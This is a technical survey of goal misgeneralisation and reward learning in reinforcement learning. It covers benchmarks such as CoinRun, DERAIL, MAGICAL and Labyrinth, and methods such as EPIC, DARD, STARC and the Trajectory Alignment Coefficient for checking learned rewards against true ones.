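In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct throughout training but the agent competently pursues something else in new environments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the goal that a developer or user provides is itself an imperfect proxy. A misidentified reward is a form of goal misspecification, even though it is learned by an algorithm rather than written by a person.

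The best-known example uses CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the usual levels, where the coin is at the far right, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The success rate understates how completely the agents ignored the coin, because an agent running right often hits it by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better just because it was better at staying alive.

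Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was aiming for the wall behind the coin's usual position. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the network that estimated future reward during training gave its highest values just in front of the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The policy and the value estimate had therefore learned different wrong goals, even though the reward was correct.

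It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. In another of their experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more in mazes with crosses, rings and other objects. They trained 298 agents, some on one goal and some on two in succession, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They predicted the agents' choices well with a simple model of how each stage of training changes the value of colours and shapes.

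Agents trained on one goal and then another also kept some attraction to features of the first goal, even when the second didn't share them. This supports using a new agent in a retraining test, though the study covers only one type of network and one training algorithm.

### More varied levels, or harder ones

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

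*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share of such levels sometimes isn't enough. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese that is in the top-left corner in 99 percent of training mazes, and returns range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimal average return can produce that policy.

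Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but a lot when it's elsewhere, so training shifts to those mazes. They proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return under any mixture of the available levels.

In these experiments, ordinary training on random levels needed the two goals to be distinguishable in about 10 percent of levels in two environments, and about 1 percent in a third. The most flexible regret-based method succeeded in all three with as few as one such level in 100,000, but only when it was given the highest possible return for each level. When it had to estimate that return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment.

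These guarantees assume that the reward is right in unusual levels, but a reward learned from few demonstrations may not be. If the learned reward is for reaching the corner, a mouse that goes there has zero regret under that reward, so selecting mazes by regret would not single out the ones that expose the mistake.

### Telling the two failures apart

Suppose an agent trained on a learned reward in layouts A and B is now in layout C, where the goal is directly below the start. It walks around the lava to the right end of the middle row, where the goal used to be. The cause could be a reward for reaching that square, or a correct reward for reaching the goal combined with a policy that learned to go right. Scoring both routes by the learned reward tells them apart:

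| Route in layout C | True return | Score if the reward is for the goal | Score if the reward is for the right-end square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the lava to the right end | 0 | 0 | 5.90 |
| One step down to the goal | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The reward is wrong if it scores the agent's route higher than the step down. If it scores the step down higher, it ranks the two routes correctly and the fault is in the policy. Langosco and colleagues draw the same distinction between an agent with a misspecified reward, which scores well on the reward it was trained on, and an agent with a misgeneralised goal, which scores badly on it.

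The remedies also differ, because training a new agent in layout C would teach it to step down only if the reward were correct. With the wrong reward, more training there would just make the agent better at reaching the wrong square.

A low score on the learned reward could also mean that the agent lacks a skill. To identify such cases, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a trajectory came from an agent pursuing some goal rather than from an unoptimised policy. In their gridworld, the probability was 0.9999 for an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation is practical only in small environments, but you can often get the same answer by watching the agent.

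None of this requires knowing the true reward, as long as someone can demonstrate good behaviour in the new layout for comparison. But a reward that passes in one layout can fail in another. For example, a reward with a lava penalty of 2 passes in layout C but fails in layout D.

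## Which test environments expose these failures?

The standard benchmarks for learning from demonstrations expose few of these failures, because they test the agent in nearly the same conditions that the expert faced when demonstrating the task.

### Why the usual test hides overfitting

In MountainCar and Hopper, a method with no idea of the goal can score about as well as the expert by copying its recorded actions, because every episode starts in almost the same position. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, recorded one expert episode, which scored −106.45, and replayed the same actions blindly in 100 new episodes. The average score was −104.87, which is better than the −110 needed to count as solved. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they looked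 up the most similar recorded state at every step and repeated what the expert had done there. This scored 3,530, and the expert scored 3,536.

An agent trained on an uninformative reward can also score well. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) trained a Hopper agent on GAIL's reward, using a discriminator that had never seen a demonstration and output 0.5 for everything. The agent received about 0.69 at every step, whatever it did. It still reached roughly a third of the expert's score, more than a behavioural clone, because Hopper's true reward also includes a bonus for staying upright.

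There are two main ways to build a more revealing test. One is to make tiny environments that each contain a single trap, so that a failure points to its cause. However, a method can pass all of these and still fail on anything complicated. The other is to take a richer task, collect all the demonstrations in one scene, and then change one property of the scene at a time. This shows what the learner depended on, such as an object's position or colour, but usually not whether the reward or the policy caused the failure.

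### Single traps: DERAIL

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) took the first approach in *DERAIL* and compared their tasks to unit tests in software. They ran maximum-entropy IRL, behavioural cloning, several implementations of GAIL and AIRL, and the preference method of Christiano and colleagues. They trained each method 15 times on each task, for 500,000 steps per run. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for an optimal one. The demonstrations contained as many steps as the training, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failures.

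*InitShift* is a tree with two left-or-right choices. The left branch leads to leaves worth +1 and −1, and the right branch to leaves worth −1 and +2. The expert starts at the root and goes right twice to earn +2. The learner starts on the left branch, where going left earns +1 and going right earns −1. The expert never visits this branch, so its demonstrations contain no information about which leaf there is better.

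On InitShift, the methods that learned from demonstrations inevitably failed. Rewards that depended only on the state gave roughly random behaviour, for a score near 0. Rewards that also depended on the action did worse than random, because the expert had only ever gone right and the reward came to favour going right in general. Always going right scores −1. The preference method succeeded because it compares the learner's own trajectories, which include both leaves. InitShift therefore tests the type of feedback more than the algorithm.

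*ProcGoal* is the closest of these tasks to procedural generation. The agent starts at a random point on a large grid, with the goal ten steps away in a random direction, and loses points at each step in proportion to its distance from the goal. It receives only its own coordinates and the goal's. There are about 808,000 combinations of start and goal, and 500,000 steps allow roughly 16,700 episodes, so the learner sees at most 2 percent of the combinations. To succeed, it must learn a rule based on the difference between the two positions.

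Behavioural cloning matched the expert on ProcGoal. Most other methods did reasonably well but fell short of the expert, and their results varied a lot between runs. This is some evidence against the idea that learning a reward always generalises better than copying. On two other tasks, following a random parabola and sorting a list, cloning performed close to random. Freire and colleagues suspect that cloning does better on ProcGoal because the positions and actions are discrete. However, the expert and the learner start from the same distribution of states, and the expert data is abundant. Running ProcGoal with ten demonstrations would be a better test of the problem that Sestini and colleagues found.

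*NoisyObs* tests whether an algorithm can ignore irrelevant inputs. The agent must walk from a corner of a five-by-five grid to the centre and stay there. Its input is two coordinates followed by 20 random numbers. Cloning was again nearly optimal, while one of the three GAIL implementations did much worse than the other two.

On a slightly larger grid, the preference method's average return was higher with 50 random numbers than with either 5 or 500. Freire and colleagues think that a little noise helps by keeping the agent's behaviour varied. The method collects comparisons of the current agent's behaviour. If the agent reaches a good state that the reward model hasn't learned about, the model may score it too low. The agent then avoids that state, so no later comparison corrects the mistake. Making a tenth of the agent's actions random while collecting comparisons gave more stable results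 across the tasks.

A method can pass NoisyObs and still fail on the distractors in Reacher. The agent can't influence the random numbers in NoisyObs, so a reward that wrongly adds points for high numbers doesn't change which policy is best. The Reacher arm controlled the irrelevant input, so it could raise its score by spinning faster.

### Ending the episode early, or never

Most implementations of adversarial methods treat every reward after an episode ends as zero. The agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode if the learned reward is always positive, and by ending it as soon as possible if the reward is always negative. This fault can look like success, even though the agent's behavior may have little to do with the demonstrations.

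Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. Here are the best possible discriminator's outputs, with the two common forms of GAIL's reward:

| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of agent's steps | D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D |
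|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0% | 25% | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 2 to the goal | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 1.10 | −0.41 |

With γ = 0.99 and the positive form, the expert's route is worth 1.78 and the route with the loop is worth 2.44. The discriminator correctly gives the backward step no reward, but the agent collects the reward for the first step twice. The negative form removes the incentive to loop, but it penalises every step, so it fails in tasks where the expert aims to keep going. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so the agent may learn to end episodes before it learns anything else.

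Freire and colleagues designed two tasks in which the agent can alternate between two states for ten steps or leave early for a third state that ends the episode. Every state is worth +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. Two of the three GAIL implementations they tested matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. Testing on only one task could therefore have made an implementation look excellent or useless, depending on the task.

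The preference method's performance on these tasks ranged from random to expert, depending on the run. It compared segments of equal length in which every state had the same value, so the comparisons contained no information and the reward model kept its random starting values. T-REX has a less extreme version of this problem with the reward for an ordinary step.

To remedy this, Kostrikov and colleagues treat a finished episode as one more state, in which the agent stays forever, and learn a reward for that state too. They tested this method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely with the always-positive reward but soon learned the tasks with the remedy.

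*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out a weakness in this remedy. The reward for finishing doesn't distinguish success from failure if both lead to the same final state. In CoinRun, for example, collecting the coin and hitting an obstacle both end the level. Fixed-length episodes like those of Sestini and colleagues avoid the problem.

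### How much of a DERAIL failure is the reward's fault?

The suite includes agents trained on the true reward, and most of their runs performed nearly as well as the expert. If a reward-learning method fails where those agents succeed, either it learned a bad reward or its policy trained badly while the reward was changing. The scores don't show which, because they come from the policy trained alongside the reward. On the sorting task, even agents trained on the true reward didn't always match the expert, so a low score there is weaker evidence against the learned reward.

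Some tasks show why a method fails. In RiskyPath, the agent can take a safe route to the goal or gamble on a shortcut that ends in a state worth −100 half the time. The original maximum-entropy method did poorly because it assumes the expert can choose the outcome of the gamble. The later causal version, which drops that assumption, did well.

### One scene, many variants: MAGICAL

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-dimensional world in which a robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around. Its eight tasks include arranging blocks in a line, and finding a duplicate of a given block and moving it into a marked region. People demonstrated each task in one fixed starting scene, and each training run used ten of their demonstrations. The researchers chose scenes from which a person could work out the goal. Every episode of a task has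 the same length, so when it ends gives no clue to the goal.

They then tested the policies in new variants of the scene. A score of 1 means a perfect result and 0 is what a robot that does nothing gets. These are averages over the tasks to which each change applies:

| What changes | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Positions, slightly | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Friction and motor strength, slightly | 0.61 | 0.70 |
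| Shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Positions, completely | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Number of objects, with their positions, colours and shapes | 0.08 | 0.09 |

On the duplicate-finding task, GAIL scored 0.98 in the original scene and 0.97 after small shifts, but only 0.23 with new colours and 0.10 with new positions. On another task, where the robot has to remove the one block that doesn't match the colour of its region, it often drove along a similar forward arc wherever it started.

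Two of the rows are less informative than they look. The changes to friction and motor strength are deliberately small, so the small drop in performance isn't evidence that these methods would cope with an icy floor. The test that changes the number of objects also changes everything else about them, including their positions. Most policies already failed when only the positions changed, so we can't tell from that row whether the number matters.

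### What helped, and what didn't

Toyer and colleagues tried three common ways to make learning more robust. The first four rows below repeat each method with and without data augmentation, which here means slightly shifting, rotating, recolouring and adding noise to the training images:

| Method | Original scene | New colours | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Cloning, no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
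| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GAIL, no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Cloning, all tasks together | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| GAIL, all tasks together | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Cloning, fixed camera | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| GAIL, fixed camera | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

Augmentation helped GAIL a lot, even in the original scene. Nearly all the benefit for cloning came from shifting and rotating the images. Varying the colours slightly did little to help with new colours.

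Training one network on all eight tasks was mostly useless or harmful. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to identify the task, in which case the extra data would have made it more dependent on colour.

The camera normally moved and turned with the robot. In a task where the robot had to drive into a coloured region, it could therefore turn until the region was straight ahead and then go forward, which works wherever the region is. With new positions, GAIL scored 0.71 with the moving camera and 0.08 with a fixed one. With new colours, it scored 0.40 with the moving camera and 0.95 with the fixed one. A choice that removes one kind of overfitting can evidently make another worse, and a single average over all the variants would not have shown this.

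MAGICAL tests reward models only indirectly. Behavioural cloning learns no reward, and GAIL trains its policy only in the original scene, so a low score with new positions could come from a bad reward or from a policy that never learned the movements those positions require. The augmentation result is the most relevant to rewards because, for GAIL, only the discriminator received altered images, so any improvement must have come through the reward signal. A direct test would use the learned reward to train a new policy in each variant, with the benchmark's own scores as the true reward.

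### Labyrinth: mazes that never repeat

MAGICAL has one demonstration scene per task. Labyrinth, the benchmark that Gavenski and Rodrigues introduced in September 2025, has separate sets of mazes for training, validation and testing, and checks that no maze appears in more than one set. The agent gets an image of the whole maze. In the main experiment it always starts at the lower left and has to reach the upper right. These are success rates in five-by-five mazes for three of the six methods, including IUPE, the best of them, which learns from recordings that show the expert's states but not its actions:

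| Method | Training mazes | Unseen mazes | Same walls, new start | Same walls, new start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 37% | 2% | 40% | 0% |
| GAIL | 61% | 3% | 68% | 0% |
| IUPE | 75% | 5% | 80% | 0% |

All six methods scored zero when both the start and the goal moved. A path from lower left to upper right consists mostly of steps up and to the right, so an agent can get far by favouring those moves and largely ignoring the goal. Results from smaller, four-by-four mazes fit this explanation, as cloning solved 37 percent of unseen mazes in the usual direction but only 6 percent when the start and goal moved.

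The near-total failure in unseen mazes is less convincing as evidence against imitation, because none of the methods had even learned the training mazes properly. When Gavenski and Rodrigues trained the clone ten times as long, it solved all the training mazes and 34 percent of the unseen ones. A larger image network raised its success rate in unseen mazes to 53 percent. A good part of the original failure therefore came from undertraining and a weak network. The clone still overfit, since it failed in almost half the unseen mazes after solving all the training mazes.

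Labyrinth also scores only policies, and any practice during training took place in the training mazes, so GAIL's 3 percent is weak evidence about its reward. But the benchmark would suit a test of rewards well. Its transition law is known and its mazes are small, so a program could calculate the best policy for any learned reward in any unseen maze. A wrong turn by that policy would then be due to the reward, not to a training algorithm.

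### The Imitator Game: when the motion no longer works

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, published in August 2026, test whether a robot can watch a video of a person and achieve the same thing in its own surroundings. They grade the mismatch in four levels. If a person makes tea by steeping a tea bag, the robot may face:

- **L0:** the same objects in the same places
- **L1:** the same tea bag in a different place
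- **L2:** loose tea leaves instead of a bag
- **L3:** matcha powder, which it has to mix instead of steep

Four policies trained on many other tasks, then on ten demonstrations of each new task. On a real robot, they succeeded in 42 percent of trials at L0 and L1, 39 percent at L2 and 29 percent at L3. The success rate of the best policy, XSkill, fell from 56 percent at L2 to 29 percent at L3. Every level had the same amount of training data, so a shortage of L3 examples doesn't explain the drop.

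Without any demonstrations of the new tasks, none of the 15 model variants succeeded in more than 13 percent of simulated trials. With ten demonstrations, one policy reached 76 percent in simulation when trained on those alone, and 84 percent when it had trained on other tasks first. Few-shot imitation can therefore work well now, at least when the robot gets demonstrations of the task it will do.

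A good reward should have its greatest advantage over a copied motion on L3, because "there is a cup of tea" stays true however someone makes it. But Zhou and colleagues tested no method that learns a reward, so their results can't show whether a learned reward would do better. Their simulated tasks include automatic success checks, which could serve as the true reward in a retraining test.

### Tests that retrain agents on the learned reward

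Some papers that propose new methods train agents on a learned reward in changed environments, though usually in only a few. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) learned rewards from preferences about driving on one track in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, then trained agents on a second track with different corners and hills. The average lap was 0.4 seconds faster with the paper's reward than with the game's default reward, and 1.4 seconds faster than with a reward fitted by the standard loss. This is good evidence that the reward transfers, but it was learned from preferences instead of demonstrations and tested on only one new track. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) runs a similar test on robots, with changed positions, viewpoints and objects.

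The most useful results for telling reward faults from policy faults come from *GRACE*, in which Sapora and colleagues had a language model write rewards as programs. They trained agents on those programs in BabyAI and trained others, with the same algorithm and the same number of steps, on the true reward. GRACE had eight expert demonstrations per task and GAIL had 2,000:

| Task | True reward | GRACE's reward | GAIL |
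|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 21% | 26% | 0% |
| Place an object between two others | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |

For the two doors, the reward learned from eight demonstrations was as good as the true one. The placing task is almost useless for judging the learned reward, because agents also failed with the true reward. Without the true-reward column, the 9 percent result would have looked like evidence of a bad learned reward.

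The learned reward in the matching-door task is flawed, even though GRACE's rewards perfectly separated expert from non-expert behaviour on held-out trajectories. It could favour the wrong behaviour, or it could be correct but give an untrained agent too little guidance. Sapora and colleagues saw the second problem in the task with two doors, where agents got stuck until the language model added rewards for intermediate progress. Tien and colleagues used the learned reward in Reacher to score agents trained on the true reward, and the same test with GRACE's program would help show which explanation is right.

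BabyAI generates its levels, so these agents probably practised in many layouts that weren't in the eight demonstrations. But the paper doesn't hold out specific levels for testing. Its programs also read a labelled map, as in MiniGrid, which makes this an easier test than Procgen.

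## How can a learned reward be checked directly?

Retraining an agent is the most convincing test of a learned reward, but it is slow, and a good result shows only that the reward works in the environment where the agent trained. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give an example with three places, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. If A is reachable, a retrained agent goes there and passes the test. If A is blocked elsewhere, the same reward leads the agent to C, the user's last choice. A bad result can also mislead, because the training algorithm may have failed to optimise a good reward.

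Alternatively, researchers can examine the reward function itself. In a benchmark, where they know the true reward, they can measure how far the learned reward is from it. Elsewhere, they have to inspect the learned reward or compare its scores with a person's judgement.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) measures the distance between two reward functions without any training. Potential shaping and rescaling change a reward's values without changing the best policy, so subtracting one reward from the other wouldn't work. EPIC first removes the shaping and then uses a correlation, which ignores scale.

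The first step replaces each reward r with

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, independently of each other. Shaping that lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s) also lowers their average by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term with s′ does the same for the next state, and the last term removes any constant.

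The second step takes a sample of transitions, computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

In the example with three places, let the reward depend only on where the agent goes:

| Going to | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
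| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

There is no shaping here, so the first step only subtracts the mean. This leaves 1, 0 and −1 for the true reward and 1, −1 and 0 for the learned one. Over all nine moves, including staying put, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. A retraining test with A reachable would have shown no regret.

Shaping the true reward with a potential of 10 in C and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9, raises the reward for moving from A to C from 0 to 9 and subtracts 10 from the reward for every move that starts in C. The plain correlation between the shaped and unshaped rewards is −0.48, although the best policy is the same. In EPIC's first step, the average shaped reward is 4 for moves from A, −6 for moves from C and 0.67 overall. The reward for moving from A to C therefore becomes 9 + 0.9 × (−6) − 4 − 0.9 × 0.67 = −1, the same as without shaping. The other eight moves also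 match, so the distance is 0.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret, even under a new transition law:

regret ≤ 16K‖r‖D / (1 − γ)

‖r‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is chosen so that no transition is more than K times as common under either optimal policy as it is in the sample. On a grid of 25 squares with four actions, uniform sampling guarantees only that K is at most 2,500. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then 400,000 times ‖r‖D, so even a distance of 0.001 guarantees almost nothing. In practice, the theorem implies that the sample should include every transition that an optimal agent might make.

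### The choice of transitions

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts how well new agents perform when trained on a learned reward, using the maze task Fu and colleagues had used to test AIRL. They learned four rewards with the wall in one position and measured each reward's distance from the true one using three samples: random play, expert play and a mixture. They then trained new agents on the learned rewards in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

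| Reward | EPIC, random play | EPIC, expert play | EPIC, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
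| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separated the good from the bad among the four learned rewards with every sample tested, including for the moved wall. The policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards had scored −5.4 and −5.1, so watching them would not have revealed the fault. The state-only version of AIRL failed here, although Fu and colleagues had found that it transferred in this task.

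Gleave and colleagues wrote the last reward by hand to break the method. It equals the true reward except at one spot far from the goal, where it gives more reward than the goal does. An expert has no reason to go there, so the distance is practically zero with expert play, yet agents trained on this reward fail. The problem showed up only with the mixture, because it included both skilled play and wandering. Similarly, in the example with three places, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0 if the sample contains no moves to C. A few expert demonstrations are therefore a poor sample for checking a reward, even for someone who knows the true one.

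### DARD: keep to possible transitions

EPIC's first step pairs each state with next states drawn from anywhere in the sample, so a home robot may appear to jump across the room in one step. A neural network that never trained on such a jump may output any number for it. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, demonstrated this with a reward that matched the true reward, apart from shaping, on every possible transition and was random on impossible ones. In a game of dodging bouncing balls, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, but agents trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward.

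Their own distance, DARD, changes the first step to

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S″) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S′, A, S″)]

A model of the environment now supplies the random states. S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Only the last term can still contain impossible moves, and those are at least between nearby states.

In Reacher, agents scored 82 with a reward fitted to true reward values and 33 with one learned from preferences. On transitions from random play, the EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.182 for the fitted reward and 0.165 for the preference-learned one, which is the wrong order. The DARD distances, 0.050 and 0.064, were in the right order. But a difference of 0.014 in DARD distance accompanied a 60 percent drop in return, so DARD is better for ranking rewards than for setting a threshold for an acceptable reward. It is also unreliable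 when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

### STARC: guarantees for one transition law

DARD came without a regret bound. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, supplied one for a family of distances that ignore a further kind of harmless difference. Say a step on an icy floor ends in square X or square Y with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for X and 0 for Y are then equivalent to 5 for each, since the agent can't choose where it lands. One version of STARC starts by replacing the reward with

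c(r)(s, a) = E[r(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

S′ follows the transition law, and V is the return under r of a fixed policy, such as moving at random. The method then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between the two scaled results.

Skalse and colleagues measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They prove that worst-case regret lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance, so a small distance is sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC has neither property, because its regret bound depends on ‖r‖, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same reward.

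Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states, the distances correlated with regret at 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the matching version of STARC. STARC is harder to compute in larger environments, where it has to be estimated from samples. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked four altered rewards in the right order. The shaped copy was closest to the true reward, and the true reward with its sign reversed was farthest, at 1.71.

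STARC's guarantee holds only for the transition law used to calculate the distance. The shaped reward that encoded layout A's old controls has a STARC distance of exactly 0 from the true reward under the old law, but it fails once the controls are rewired. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the law of the environment where the agent will be evaluated, so the distance has to be recalculated for each new law. DARD also assumes that the law will stay much the same. EPIC doesn't depend on the law, which helps when the floor might turn icy, but only if the learned reward is sensible on transitions outside its training data.

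### What changes when levels vary

The tests in these three papers used a moved wall, randomly placed goals and small random environments, not levels from a game generator. The moved wall is the closest to a held-out level, but it is only one change to one maze.

Generated levels can also make the calculation wrong, because the state includes the layout. If EPIC draws its random states from a pool of many levels, it evaluates the reward on moves in which the walls change position. Sampling states from one level at a time avoids this, as does using DARD with the game's own simulator. Sampling by level also gives a separate distance for each level, whereas a single average would hide the errors of a reward that is right in 95 levels and badly wrong in five. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) builds on EPIC to address another common difficulty, samples that contain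 few of the possible transitions.

All of these distances need a second reward for comparison, usually the true one. When the true reward is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data and trusting the largest group that agrees. That is reasonable when the models make different mistakes. But if the coin was at the far right in every demonstration, they may all have learned to reward going right.

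### Looking inside the reward

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, checked learned rewards without comparing them with other rewards. They used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the reward. One kind of map measures how much the reward changes when a pixel changes slightly, and another measures how much it changes when a region is blurred. The maps suggest what the reward depends on, and the researchers tested this by editing images by hand.

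In one gridworld, the goal was a block in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the true reward was 1 when the agent covered it. The reward model received images from before and after each move. It needed the first image to locate the goal, but the saliency map showed that it relied almost entirely on the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned "0 if a goal is visible, otherwise 1", which is right whenever the agent covers the only goal. The model's output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal from the image, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent covered one of them.

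In a level with two goals, agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even though it looks useless for such a level. Its output was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, which was enough to guide them. The reward would fail badly in a level containing an object that removes all the goals.

The Atari results are another reason not to judge a reward by its saliency map. In Breakout, the reward model depended on the ball, as it should. In Seaquest, it depended on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. Michaud and colleagues then removed the display and trained agents on both rewards. The Breakout agent reached 35 percent of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, and the Seaquest agent reached 58 percent, even though its reward had looked less sound on the saliency map.

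Saliency maps can also make a serious fault look minor. In Tien and colleagues' Reacher reward, for example, the weight on rotation was small but the fault was serious. Testing the reward on an edited level is usually more informative than a map because it checks for a specific mistake, such as rewarding the right-hand side instead of the coin.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) applies the same idea to behaviour. The method shows the user part of a trajectory next to an alternative, with the average reward of each. The alternative is also a trajectory, so the agent could always follow it, which is not guaranteed for a hand-edited image. The averages can mislead if the two differ in length. With a lava penalty of 2 in layout A, the path through the lava averages 2.0 per step and the detour 1.67, but the agent would choose the detour because its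 discounted return is higher.

### Comparing the reward with a person's ranking

A more systematic check is to have a person rank several trajectories and see whether the learned reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC):

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

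P counts the pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q counts the pairs that have opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts the pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 to 1.

In their example, a car can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. A fourth option, driving with a 10 percent chance of crashing, has an expected return of 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so the TAC is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

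Potential shaping adds a −Φ(s₀) term that cancels only if both trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, shaping can change the score. When levels vary, this means comparing trajectories within the same level, which also avoids mistaking an easy level for good play.

The number of trajectories can be small. In a four-by-four gridworld, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions with 1,200 trajectories and again with small subsets. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.80 with ten trajectories, 0.83 with twelve and 0.93 with 25. They had chosen trajectories of low, medium and high quality, a range that ten expert demonstrations wouldn't provide.

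Some evidence suggests that TAC helps people choose rewards that train good agents. In the same gridworld, 11 practitioners picked the better of two rewards 65 percent of the time unaided and 93 percent with the score. The choices were fairly easy for a metric, since in 11 of the 12 possible pairs one reward was almost useless. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* set a harder task, in which 11 practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. Agents trained on the adjusted rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts when the practitioner had seen the TAC and in 20 percent when the practitioner had not. The size of that effect is very uncertain because each group had only five or six people.

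The same paper also tests reward models trained to maximise a smooth version of TAC. In Reacher, with thousands of human comparisons, agents trained on these models had an average return of −23, better than the −31 from the standard loss but far below the −3.5 of agents trained on the true reward. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also uses TAC to compare five learning methods on three simulated robots, and reports values from −0.01 to 0.88 on trajectories from training.

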